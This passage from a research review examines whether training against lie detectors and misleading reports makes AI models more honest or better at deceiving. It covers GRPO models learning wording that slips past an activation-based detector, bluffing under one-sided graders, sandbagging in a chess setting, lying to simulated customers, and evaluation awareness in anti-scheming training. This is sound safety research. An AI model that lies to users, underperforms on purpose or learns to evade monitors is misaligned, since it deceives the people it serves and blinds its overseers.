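This is less than the reward for telling the truth when $t$ is greater than one third. On this calculation, a detector that catches half of all lies should be good enough. More generally, if an undetected lie earns $u$, the truth $h$ and a detected lie $c$, the break-even point is

$$t^* = \frac{u-h}{u-c}$$

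Lowering the reward for a detected lie to −10 would reduce the break-even detection rate from one in three to one in twelve. But a lie that the detector always misses would still earn a reward of 2, however harsh the penalty for detected lies.

Cundy and Gleave used these rewards to calculate how often a labeller would prefer each answer, rather than giving them to the models directly. The labeller would prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, and a detected lie to the truth 12%. (They give 5% for the second figure, but their formula gives 12%.) They then trained models on these preferences, either with DPO or by training a reward model and using it to score the model's own answers in GRPO. The table shows three of the trained models, each tested on 100 questions.

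| Training method | Lies caught during labelling | Average reward for a lie | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 57% | 0.29 | 93% |
| GRPO | 95% | −0.85 | 8% |
| DPO | 82% | −0.46 | 15% |

A truthful answer received a reward of 1 in every case, so the break-even calculation predicts that all three models would be honest. More generally, when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, models trained with GRPO lied in over 85% of their answers. Models trained with DPO lied in less than 25% of theirs at realistic detection rates.

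That 25% is less impressive than it sounds, because Llama lied in about 22% of its answers before any of this training. Many of those lies were trivial or came from examples with a background in which someone had compromised the assistant. At the top of its range, DPO left the model about as deceptive as it was at the start, although the 15% in the table is an improvement.

### Why the break-even point failed

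The calculation treats every lie as equally likely to be caught. But $t$ describes the lies in the dataset, and a model trained with GRPO writes its own. If the detector catches a share $q$ of the model's current lies, the average reward for lying is $2 - 3q$, and the model can lower $q$ by changing how it lies.

GRPO is well suited to finding such changes because it scores each of the model's answers, here eight per question, against their average. Suppose three of the answers are a lie the detector would catch, with a reward of −1, a truthful answer, with a reward of 1, and a lie the detector would miss, with a reward of 2. The average of these three is about 0.67, so the truthful answer is 0.33 above it and the undetected lie is 1.33 above it. The model also learns how to avoid detection from the difference between the two lies.

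DPO never compared a detected lie with an undetected one about the same facts, because each question came with only one lie. Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO models mainly learned how often labellers preferred lies overall. At a detection rate of 70%, labellers preferred the lie in about 30% of pairs.

The GRPO model that lied 93% of the time both lied more often and avoided detection better, getting nearly all of its lies past the detector used in its training. The detector read the activations of the original, frozen Llama as it processed each answer, so the model evaded it through its choice of words. The detector still gave many of these lies higher suspicion scores than truthful answers. A stricter threshold could have caught them, but it would also have flagged more truthful answers.

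It is just as puzzling that the GRPO model was honest. With a detector that catches 95% of lies, the other 5% still receive a higher reward than the truth, so a model that learned to tell only those lies could have lied all the time. One reason it didn't is that the reward model was trained on too few undetected lies to learn what they had in common. In a related experiment, the reward model recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the detection rate was 70%, but about 35% when it was 88%. The trained model's rate of lying fell much more over this range, from about 90% to about 25%, and Cundy and Gleave doubt that the reward model alone can explain this.

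Giving the reward model better information made it harder to produce honest models. When the reward model trained on the exact rewards and not just on labellers' preferences, the detector had to catch more than about 75% of lies before GRPO produced honest models, up from about 60%. With preferences alone, GRPO had produced honest models partly because the reward model hadn't learned where the detector was weak.

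Strengthening the KL penalty, which discourages drift from a reference model, also reduced deception, from as much as 95% of answers to as little as 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies. In theory, the optimal model under a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the reference model writes an undetectable lie 5% of the time and otherwise tells the truth, and the lie earns 1 more reward than the truth, then a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies the odds of lying by about 22,000 and the model lies almost always. When $\beta$ is 0.5, the odds rise about sevenfold and the model lies 28% of the time.

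This protection depends on having a fairly honest reference model. A KL penalty strong enough to limit lying also limits useful changes to the model. Cundy and Gleave point out that developers of reasoning models have been using weaker and weaker KL penalties.

### Larger models and false alarms

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026), from the same research group, tested whether larger models learn a detector's weaknesses more quickly. It used Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights and adjusted the KL penalty so that every model drifted about equally far from its reference model. When the detector caught 99% of lies during labelling, the share of undetected deceptive answers was 34% in the smallest model and 14% in the largest.

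The larger reward models learned to favour undetected lies more strongly, at least when the detection rate was 80% or lower. The final models still weren't more deceptive, and Hollinsworth and colleagues think this is because the larger reference models lied less to begin with. The result is encouraging, but the trend may not hold for a model that starts out less honest, and the researchers ran few experiments on the largest model.

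They also tested a cheaper method that rejects every flagged answer without asking an expensive labeller. A truthful answer that the detector flags by mistake then gets −1 instead of 1. If this happens to a share $f$ of truthful answers, honesty earns $1 - 2f$ on average and the break-even point becomes

$$t^* = \frac{1 + 2f}{3}$$

With no false alarms, the detector again has to catch more than one third of lies. If it flags half of all truthful answers, it has to catch more than two thirds. False alarms can become that common when the detector was trained on a different kind of text.

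In Cundy and Gleave's preliminary runs with this method, lying became more common again when the detection rate exceeded 90%, where false alarms were also most frequent. Hollinsworth and colleagues found no such increase, even with a false-alarm rate of about 50% in a model with 8 billion weights. Their study is newer and larger, but its KL control may have kept the models from drifting far enough to exploit the false alarms.

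### Rewards that change as the model improves

As Cundy and Gleave's models trained, they got better at avoiding the detector, so lying earned them more reward. Honesty can also come to earn more reward as a model's skills improve. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied tasks in which a grader can check only one of two possible answers. A model reads a Python function and either says it is correct or reports a bug and gives an input on which the function fails. The grader can check a bug report by running the function on that input, but it rewards "correct" without checking.

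Suppose "correct" always earns $b$, a valid failing input earns $r$ and an invalid one earns nothing. If the model's failing inputs are valid a share $p$ of the time, reporting a bug pays more on average than bluffing when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their tests on logic puzzles with the same structure. When this ratio started above 1, no run ended with the model bluffing nearly all the time. When it started slightly below 1, the result depended on whether the model improved fast enough. In four runs at a ratio of 0.95, honest verdicts fell to between 6% and 48%, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. Only valid work earned a reward, so the model's success rate rose from 77% to about 86%, which was enough to make honesty the better choice.

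In a control experiment, honest verdicts were rewarded at random, with the same initial average reward as before but nothing extra for better work. All four models ended up bluffing almost all the time, so the difference came from whether a model could earn more by getting better at the honest task.

Before training, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to the model's activations to separate the two kinds of puzzle. It could still separate them after training in the models that bluffed. Those models still contained the information, but their answers didn't reflect it, so this result fits the definition of deception better than Wen and colleagues' does.

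A developer might respond by rewarding honesty much more, but this can also go wrong. Before Bottman and Oblomkov set the ratio to 3, two code models called correct programs correct about three quarters of the time or more. Afterward, they did so only about half the time. The models had learned to report bugs that didn't exist, much like an agent that warns of skipped tests when all 50 have run. Bottman and Oblomkov had more success when they rewarded honest verdicts generously at first, then lowered the reward once the model had become better at giving them.

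### Learning when deception is punished

Even a model that deceives less often overall may have learned to avoid deception only in certain situations. For example, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which 20% were fish recipes that contained something poisonous and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip.

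They also tried to repair a misaligned model. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest conversation. The second stage removed nearly all the misaligned answers to ordinary prompts. When the prompt asked for an answer in a format that resembled the code training, the rate of misaligned answers was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without that format. A standard test wouldn't include such prompts, so it would miss this remaining misalignment.

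Adding good examples can strengthen the bad behaviour in the situations where it remains. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples of reward hacking, all under a prompt whose only instruction was to satisfy a grading script. With that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time, not much more than the untrained model's 4.3%. They then replaced 80% of the examples with the untrained model's own answers to similar tasks, under an ordinary assistant prompt. The misalignment rate rose to 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and was 4.5% under the ordinary one.

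Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple statistical model. When every training example shows the same kind of task, the same prompt and the same bad behaviour, the behaviour could be linked to either the task or the prompt. Adding good examples of the same task under a different prompt shows that the link is to the prompt. Good examples of unrelated tasks had less effect because they provided less of a contrast.

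The models are small, the misalignment rates are the highest from each run, and Clarke and colleagues present the statistical model only as a possible explanation. Neither they nor Dubiński and colleagues penalised the bad behaviour. But the result is what we would expect from Winston's argument. When two sets of examples match in most respects, the difference between them stands out, and here that difference was the prompt.

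The same thing could happen to a developer who trains an agent against misleading reports. Suppose the grader can read test logs from Python projects but not Java projects, so it penalises "every test that ran passed" in Python and rewards it in Java. The developer wants the agent to learn "mention skipped tests", but "mention skipped tests in Python projects" fits the rewards better. Collecting more pairs of reports would only strengthen the evidence for the second rule, because the labels show which reports the grader punished, not which were deceptive.

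This is less likely if the grader's mistakes follow no pattern that the agent can detect. A developer could also train only on projects whose logs the grader can read, so that the agent is never rewarded for hiding skipped tests. The agent might still behave differently on Java projects, though, because it never learned what to do there. It would be safer to have people label some Java reports as well.

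Cundy and Gleave recommend a detector that catches more than 90% of lies, off-policy training, a strong KL penalty and a second monitor that is not used in training. The second monitor is useful because a model that has learned to get past one detector may not get past another. The developer can easily spoil this check by repeatedly changing the training until the second monitor stops raising alarms, because doing so starts to select for models that can get past both.

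Random checks by people avoid part of the problem. In Cundy and Gleave's main setup, the detector method would send about 54,600 of 120,000 answers to expensive labellers. If the developer spread those checks at random instead, a lie would get an average reward of about 0.64, still less than the truth would get. (The paper gives −0.29, but its formula gives 0.64.) Rewording a lie won't make it less likely to be caught, as long as the agent can't predict which reports will be checked and the checkers can recognise a misleading one.

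The original break-even calculation then holds, since every lie has the same chance of being caught. A harsher penalty also becomes useful, because it reduces the number of reports the developer has to check. With a reward of −1 for a detected lie, the developer has to check more than a third of all reports, but with −10, one in twelve would be enough. However, rare and very large penalties may make training unstable. The checkers would also need the test log, because without it they too would take "every test that ran passed" as good news.

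## How often models lie and how well they lie after training

To deceive someone, a lie has to achieve its purpose as well as get past a detector, and the person hearing it can ask questions, look up the rules and refuse to give way. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations used to measure how often an agent lies and how often its lies work. The researchers then trained a small model further and measured both again.

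### Checking that the agent knows the truth

In one KnownLieBench case, a customer has bought a charging station that arrived without its power adapter and wants a refund to a Visa card, which the shop's policy entitles them to. Before the conversation starts, with nothing at stake, the model playing the agent reads the policy and the order record and states what the shop owes the customer. The conversation counts towards the lie scores only if the model gets this right. Ren and colleagues use neutral questions in MASK for the same purpose, but MASK tests single answers. In KnownLieBench, the agent has to hold a conversation of up to ten turns and then issue either the refund or store credit.

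The benchmark has 112 cases, 14 in each of eight areas such as airline refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The customer is in the right in 64 of them, and refusing is correct in the other 48. Those 48 cases test whether the agent and the judge can tell a justified refusal from a lie.

The researchers ran every case under three prompts. The control prompt instructs the agent to resolve the request accurately. The incentive prompt gives it a business reason to refuse, for instance that cash refunds count against its performance and that it should avoid one "by any means available", but doesn't mention lying. The instructed prompt tells the agent to deny the customer's entitlement and includes sample lies.

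A second language model plays the customer, who starts with low, medium or high trust in the agent and can look up the policy. A third, GPT-5.1, judges the transcript, and the program counts a lie only if it quotes a false claim. On 60 conversations, GPT-5.1 agreed with human labels 92.8% of the time. Because of the quotation rule, an agent that keeps quiet about the card refund isn't counted as lying. KnownLieBench therefore misses deception that uses only true statements, such as "every test that ran passed", although many of the lies it counts also leave something out.

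The deception rate is the benchmark's version of lie frequency. It gives each of the eight areas equal weight:

$$\text{DR} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{d=1}^{8} \frac{\text{lies in area } d}{\text{scored conversations in area } d}$$

The deception success rate covers only the conversations that contain a lie:

$$\text{DSR} = \frac{\sum_i L_i S_i}{\sum_i L_i}, \qquad S_i = (1 - C_i)\,W_i$$

$L_i$ is 1 if the agent lied in conversation $i$, $C_i$ is 1 if the customer caught the lie, and $W_i$ is 1 if the agent ended up withholding what the customer should have received. A lie that the customer believes still fails if the agent then issues the refund. Debt collection is an exception, because the agent is trying to obtain money that the customer doesn't owe. There, a lie succeeds if the customer doesn't catch it.

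### Nine times as many lies and no more deceived customers

Even before extra training, a model's inclination to lie can differ greatly from its ability to do so. With low-trust customers, Gemini-2.5-Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive and 88% under instruction. It could evidently deny a refund and invent a reason, but it rarely did so when it had only a business motive. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied more often under the incentive, in 53% of cases, and in 86% under instruction. GPT-5.5 didn't lie under either prompt, so there were no lies to score and its ability remains unknown.

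The success rates are more surprising. The published percentages for Gemini-2.5-Flash correspond to whole numbers of lies in 64 conversations.

| Customer's initial trust | Lies under incentive | Successful | Lies under instruction | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 6 | 3 | 56 | 3 |
| Medium | 8 | 5 | 56 | 4 |
| High | 10 | 7 | 55 | 14 |

Instructing the model to lie to distrustful customers produced 50 more lies and no more successes. Its success rate fell from 50% to 5% because it told more lies to these customers, so the drop doesn't show that the instruction made it worse at lying.

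Part of the explanation is probably how the simulated customer works. Trust runs from 0 to 1, and when a customer with trust $t$ catches a lie, it falls by

$$0.10 + 0.45\,t$$

A high-trust customer starts with a trust score of 0.85, and the first lie they catch lowers it to about 0.37, well below the 0.60 threshold under which customers become sceptical. The same customer goes through all 14 cases in an area and remembers earlier ones, so an agent that lies constantly soon faces someone who checks everything, while an agent that lies occasionally may keep the customer's trust. The instructed lies may also be less convincing in themselves, or the model may lie under the incentive mostly when a lie is easy to believe. The benchmark can't distinguish between these explanations.

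This complicates any comparison before and after training. If honesty training makes an agent lie less often, customers have fewer reasons to distrust it, and its remaining lies may succeed more often even if it is no better at lying. Success also depends heavily on how trusting the customer is. Among the 11 models that lied most readily, average success under the incentive was about 18% with low-trust customers and 58% with high-trust customers, while the rate of lying stayed at about 38% of conversations.

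### What further training changed

The researchers mainly trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They scored its conversations in two ways: by whether the customer got what the shop owed, and by whether GPT-5.1 found a lie in the transcript. They used the first score to train some copies to favour the customer and others to do the opposite, and the second to train some copies towards honesty and others towards lying.

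They also compared DPO with best-of-N SFT, which samples several conversations and trains only on the highest-scoring ones. The trained models then handled new cases with medium-trust customers. The brackets in the table give the 95% interval for the change from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Training | Lies under incentive | Successful lies under the control prompt |
|---|---|---|
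| **Scored by outcome:** untrained | 51% | 48% |
| SFT for the customer | 40% (−18 to −3) | 62% (−12 to +38) |
| DPO for the customer | 45% (−14 to +2) | 16% (−54 to −10) |
| SFT for the company | 52% (−8 to +9) | 62% (−10 to +36) |
| DPO for the company | 50% (−8 to +8) | 43% (−29 to +18) |
| **Scored by lie label:** untrained | 47% | 41% |
| SFT for honesty | 45% (−11 to +6) | 76% (+11 to +62) |
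| DPO for honesty | 46% (−10 to +7) | 35% (−30 to +22) |
| SFT for lying | 52% (−4 to +13) | 77% (+11 to +63) |
| DPO for lying | 55% (−1 to +15) | 59% (−6 to +45) |

The two columns come from different conversations, so multiplying them doesn't give the share of customers that a model deceived.

Only SFT on conversations in which the customer got the right outcome clearly changed how often the model lied, lowering the rate from 51% to 40%. In the charging-station case, the untrained model made up a store-credit rule for closing accounts, while the trained one refunded the card. DPO towards the same outcome probably helped too, but its interval includes no change. Training for the company's side didn't clearly increase lying, perhaps because only 10% of the untrained model's conversations had ended in the company's favor, which left few examples to learn from.

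Both SFT for lying and SFT for honesty made the model's lies far more successful. SFT for lying raised their success rate from 41% to 77%, with no clear change in how often the model lied under the incentive, so a developer who only counted lies would have missed the increase. SFT for honesty, on conversations in which GPT-5.1 had found no lie, raised the success rate to 76%, so the reward for deceiving can't have caused the increase. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* attributes it to fine-tuning on this set of conversations in general.

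It is also doubtful that these lies were deception. They come from control conversations, where the agent had no reason to lie and most of the other models tested lied in at most 2.1% of cases. The knowledge check shows only that the model knows what the customer is entitled to. If the agent then gets a deadline or a fee wrong, the judge may count an honest mistake as a lie, and as a successful one if the customer doesn't question it and leaves without the refund. A model that had become a more skilful liar should also have fooled more customers under the incentive prompt. With that prompt, customers caught 72% of the untrained model's lies, 68% after SFT for lying and 65% after SFT for honesty, and neither drop is statistically clear.

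The samples are also small, since an interval as wide as +11 to +63 is about what two dozen lies in each group would produce. The two "untrained" rows are the same model tested twice, and its success rate differed by 7 points. Across all its training experiments, the study reports 34 comparisons. Four looked significant, where chance alone would produce one or two.

The two DPO runs towards honesty are the most relevant results on negative examples, because DPO is the only one of these methods that shows the model bad conversations as bad. The success rate of the model's remaining lies fell from 48% to 16% in one run and from 41% to 35% in the other. This is mildly reassuring, since those lies should have become more successful if the training had taught the model to deceive. However, the interval for the second run still allows for a 22-point rise. The bad conversations also all came from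 the model itself, so they contained only tricks it could already produce. The study therefore provides little evidence about training against clever deceptions from other sources.

The researchers also tried 50 steps of reinforcement learning with GRPO, which had no measurable effect. The larger Qwen3.5-27B lied in 21% of cases before training and 17% or 18% after training towards honesty, a difference that chance could easily explain. It told too few lies for the researchers to estimate how often its lies succeeded.

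### Training on honest answers alone

SFT for the customer's side worked without negative examples, and Anthropic has reported larger gains with a similar approach. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (2025), Wang and colleagues took 32 models that were each dishonest in a different way and tested methods for making them more truthful. The most effective method was SFT that used only honest answers to prompts that encourage deception.

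*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a digest of recent research, reports that training on data unrelated to the tests raised average honesty from 27% to 52%. Adding certain prompts raised it to 65%, so about a third of the total gain came from prompting. After training alone, nearly half of the answers were still dishonest, and the honesty rate doesn't measure whether those answers had become more or less convincing.

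Honest training answers may not be the cause of the improvement either. *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* describes an experiment that trained models on either only true or only false answers to questions such as whether a man or a woman wrote a text, then tested them on Casademunt and colleagues' questions about subjects that Chinese models censor. Training made models less likely to repeat the official account, but true and false answers had identical effects on that measure and on deflection. Similarly, on KnownLieBench, SFT for honesty and SFT for lying both made lies more successful. Without the second group in each experiment, readers could easily have credited the content of the examples for a change that any similar training would have produced.

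### Penalising the false belief

A developer can also penalise deception by its effect on the listener, which avoids having to decide which sentences are lies. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, tried this with a model playing an estate agent who wants a buyer to view a house. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and stands in a noisy neighbourhood. Another language model estimates how likely the buyer thinks each of the five features is, before and after the conversation. The score, called belief misalignment, is

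$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{5} \left|\phi_j - b_j^{\text{end}}\right| - \sum_{j=1}^{5} \left|\phi_j - b_j^{\text{start}}\right|\right)$$

where $\phi_j$ is 1 if the house has feature $j$ and 0 otherwise, $b_j$ is the buyer's estimated probability, and $n$ is the number of messages the seller sent. A positive score means that the buyer ended up further from the truth.

Suppose the buyer starts at 0.5 on everything, a total error of 2.5. The seller mentions only the garage and the basement, and the buyer becomes certain of both, which lowers the error to 1.5. If the buyer also wrongly infers from these that the house is big, and moves to 0.9 on size, the error is 1.9. The seller said nothing false, yet the false inference raised the error by 0.4. A near miss misleads in the same way, and neither MASK nor KnownLieBench would count it. The score has a weakness, though, because the error is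 still lower than at the start, so a seller can make up for one serious deception with several true details.

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 conversations were. The score correlated with the people's ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.67 for a count of the messages that a language model classified as deceptive.

They then used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.1-8B to lower the score, which fell from 0.42 to 0.11 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The headline reduction of 77.6% uses a different baseline, the instruction-tuned version of Llama, which scored 0.49. The seller also became worse at its job, with the average task reward falling from 0.52 to 0.40, although results varied widely between conversations.

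Belief misalignment combines how often a model misleads with how well it does so, much like the rate of successful deception per opportunity. It is a sensible measure to minimise because users care about what they end up believing. But a lower score could mean that the model misleads people less often or that it does so less convincingly. Abdulhai and colleagues tested how well existing models deceive on request, but they report no such test for the trained seller. They also trained and evaluated the seller with the same measure, so the seller may partly have learned what satisfies this particular simulated buyer.

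### Written principles and awareness of being tested

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained two of OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to recall written principles and reason about them before acting. One of the principles was against covert actions and strategic deception. The training used neither bad examples nor a score for false beliefs. On a wide range of tests unlike the training tasks, o3's rate of covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly, fell from 13% to 0.4%.

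The training also made the models more likely to mention in their reasoning that somebody might be testing them. The researchers found that this awareness reduced covert actions and that removing it increased them, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement. A model that knows when nobody is checking is also better able to deceive, so part of the apparent avoidance could be more skilful deception.

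### Honest data with and without deceptive examples

None of these studies was designed to compare training on honest data alone with training on the same honest data plus deceptive counterparts. KnownLieBench comes closest, because best-of-N SFT trains only on the better conversations, while DPO trains on both better and worse ones. With the outcome score, SFT reduced lying to 40% and DPO reduced it to 45%, but the few lies on control prompts succeeded 62% of the time after SFT and only 16% after DPO. However, the methods differ in more than their data. The researchers used a learning rate 20 times higher for SFT, which alone could explain why SFT changed the model's behaviour more.

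Abdulhai and colleagues' results allow a similar comparison. SFT on filtered conversations gave a belief misalignment of 0.25, and KTO, a method that learns from separate examples marked good or bad, gave 0.28. This difference is negligible relative to the variation between conversations. The SFT model's task reward stayed at 0.52, while the KTO model's was 0.39. If the filter kept only the less deceptive conversations, as the name suggests, the bad examples did not reduce deception further and may have made the model a less effective seller.

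A third experiment suggests that the source of the bad examples matters. In self-report fine-tuning, a model sees a wrong answer in its own earlier turn and learns to admit the mistake when asked. The original method used wrong answers supplied to the model (off-policy examples) and damaged its factual reliability. *Off-policy honesty training generalizes better than on* replaced them with errors the model had made itself (on-policy examples), which largely preserved its reliability. Unexpectedly, the training then carried over much less well to tests in which the model was under pressure to conceal something. The researchers looked for the reason but found little conclusive evidence.

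## Whether lessons about one kind of lie carry over to others

No collection of misleading reports can cover every way to mislead, so a developer who trains a model against such a collection is relying on the lesson to carry over to other kinds of deception. The worry that this training teaches the model how to deceive also depends on lessons carrying over, because an agent that has learned only how to disguise skipped tests can't use that to mislead anyone about a loan.

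### Detectors trained on half the lies

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tested whether learning to recognise some lies helps a model recognise others. They collected about 200,000 labelled answers from open models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. In one, they told a model playing chess that it would be deleted if its rating rose above 1200, and the model chose a weaker move. In another, they showed a model several examples with the right answer starred, then starred a wrong answer to a new question. The model picked the starred answer and justified it without mentioning the star. Other settings led models to agree with a user's mistaken opinion or to give a company's false account of a product recall.

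Hopkins and colleagues looked for lies by comparing each model's answer under pressure with its answer to a neutral question, much as MASK does. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies with all the facts available, which changed about 25% of the labels. Like MASK, this method would rarely detect a report like "every test that ran passed".

They then used SFT to train versions of Gemma 3, an open model, to read a transcript and answer whether it contained a lie. Each detector trained on half of the lie types and was tested on the other half. The researchers measured success with AUROC, the probability that a detector finds a randomly chosen lie more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful answer:

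$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{lie}} > s_{\text{truth}})$$

where $s$ is the detector's suspicion score. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Training raised the score from 0.60 to 0.95 on the lie types it included. On the other types the detectors reached only 0.70 to 0.75, hardly better than asking the model without training it.

The gap in AUROC is larger in practice than it looks. Suppose the suspicion scores of lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, and the developer tolerates false alarms on 5% of truthful answers. A detector with an AUROC of 0.95 then catches about 75% of lies, and one with 0.72 about 21%. In Cundy and Gleave's experiments, reinforcement learning mostly produced models that lied when the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies.

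When training on one kind of lie helped with another, the two looked similar. Training on cases where a model denied being able to handle ASCII text helped with the deliberately bad chess, where the model also pretends to lack an ability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. Adding more kinds of lie to the training data didn't help either, and most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

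### Doubtful labels and large models

Hopkins and colleagues offer three possible explanations. One is that the process that writes a model's explanation of a starred answer may have no information about the star's effect. The explanation would then be a guess rather than an attempt to hide that effect. Training can't teach a model to report a cause it has no access to.

Some of the labelled lies may also be fixed responses to a cue. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a 2025 paper, argues that ordinary fine-tuning shapes a model's actions but not its beliefs, so a model trained to lie may have learned only such a response. An unsure model that agrees with a user may be doing something similar. In one of the settings that tested agreement, 46% of the labels were unstable when GPT-5 reviewed them.

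Finally, the pressure may change what the model treats as true. While playing a press officer, a model may treat a packaging defect as the real reason for the recall.

If the model agrees by reflex, or if a role changes its beliefs, some of the labels are wrong, and a detector trained on them can learn little except what each setting looks like. The result may therefore underestimate how well a detector would work on coding reports, where a program can check the log and the labels should be more accurate.

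It may also be too pessimistic about large models. Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99 with only a simple prompt, so attempts to improve it by fine-tuning were inconclusive. A model of that size seems to have a usable concept of lying already. But many of these transcripts contain a threat or a role that gives the model an obvious reason to lie, which logs of ordinary coding tasks usually lack.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also found that detection improves with a model's capability. They tested four detectors on 31 open models that had been told to lie, then on 13 models they had trained to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender. For the three detectors that relied on activations or answer probabilities, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. (Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of truthful answers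 passed, so guessing again gives 0.5.) The fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, still scored 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret.

One of their detectors reads the model's activations as it answers a question about whether it lied. That detector scored 0.85 when a prompt told the model to keep the gender secret, and did much worse when training had taught the model to do so. The training therefore probably made the same lie harder to detect. A developer who tests a detector only on prompted lies could easily miss this.

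### One signal for many lies

Some of this narrowness may come from the detectors rather than the models. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to tell true statements from false ones. Classifiers trained on one kind of statement, such as facts about the world, generally worked on other kinds, such as facts about fictional characters. But they did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) when the model had changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise.

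A classifier trained on every kind of lie at once worked on all of them, so the model contains a general signal. Hopkins and colleagues tested their detectors on kinds of lies that were not in the training data, so the two results are compatible. A developer who has examples of only some kinds of deception may not be able to find the signal.

Finding a general direction for truth in a model's activations might not make the model more honest. When Ying and colleagues pushed the activations along this direction, the model's answers got slightly worse, though pushing along directions specific to one kind of truth improved them. The activity that best identifies lies of all kinds may play little part in producing them.

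*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) comes closest to studying near misses, because it separates omissions from fabrications. Luikham either instructed Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive or only gave it an incentive to, then trained classifiers on each set of answers to distinguish fabrications, omissions and honest answers.

| Training answers → test answers | Fabrications recognised | Omissions recognised | Honest answers recognised |
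|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed → incentive only | 16% | 39% | nearly 100% |
| Incentive only → instructed | 100% | 92% | 94% |

The classifiers trained on instructed lies did no better than chance at sorting the model's uninstructed answers. Simpler classifiers that only separated deceptive answers from honest ones carried over much better. Their balanced accuracy reached 0.89 from instructed to uninstructed answers and 0.98 in the other direction. Luikham suggests that uninstructed deception leaves fainter traces, and that a classifier able to detect them can easily detect the clearer traces of instructed deception. If so, a developer should prefer misleading reports from an agent's ordinary work as training examples over ones that a model wrote on request. However, the study tested only one model, and the scenarios were artificial.

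### Wrong guesses about who wrote a blog

A model can learn to produce falsehoods just as narrowly as it can learn to recognise them. In the experiment on guessing whether a man or a woman wrote a text, training on true answers and training on false ones had the same effect on the model's answers about censored subjects. The experiment also tested several ways of making training on false answers produce general dishonesty.

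The researchers gave Qwen 2.5 32B 400 blog posts and made it reason about each writer's gender and commit to an answer. It got 284 right and 116 (29%) wrong, all with plausible reasoning. They trained one copy of the model on the correct answers and another on the wrong ones. They also made a wrong version of each correct answer by changing only the final word, from "female" to "male" or the reverse.

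The shared effect was that the model repeated the Chinese government's account about 14 percentage points less often. The pattern also appeared in Gemma 3 27B and when the researchers used GRPO or ran DPO on the matched pairs.

A model's wrong guesses may not be lies, since it may not know better. For their strongest test, the researchers sampled 16 answers per post and kept 34 false ones that another model rated persuasive. A simple classifier identified the correct gender for about 25 of the 34 (74%) from the model's activations before it began to reason. Training on these answers made the model somewhat more dishonest about censored subjects but had no effect on its MASK results.

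The weak result could mean that the lesson doesn't carry over, or that training on only 34 examples may have taught the model little to begin with. The classifier is also imperfect evidence of a lie, because it shows that the activations contained information about the writer's gender, but the model might not have given the correct answer if asked neutrally. The researchers also told the model to play a deceiver who privately knew the truth, but this had no consistent effect.

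### When bad examples change everything else

The effects of training on other kinds of bad examples can spread far beyond the trained task. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without being asked for it and without warning the user. As Dubiński and colleagues recount, the model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about factual questions, although none of this was in the training data. This effect is called emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers to a set of unrelated questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

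Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, tested whether dishonesty spreads in the same way. They trained small models on correct, subtly wrong or severely wrong answers about three subjects, then ran DeceptionBench, which tests whether a model's final answer contradicts what it believes. The table gives the share of deceptive answers. Before training, that share was 26.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21.1% for Qwen2.5-7B.

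| Model and training subject | Correct answers | Subtly wrong | Severely wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, code | 24.7% | 31.6% | 26.8% |
| Llama, mathematics | 24.0% | 24.3% | 31.1% |
| Llama, medicine | 22.2% | 29.4% | 34.5% |
| Qwen, code | 20.0% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Qwen, mathematics | 21.7% | 22.2% | 20.0% |
| Qwen, medicine | 17.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |

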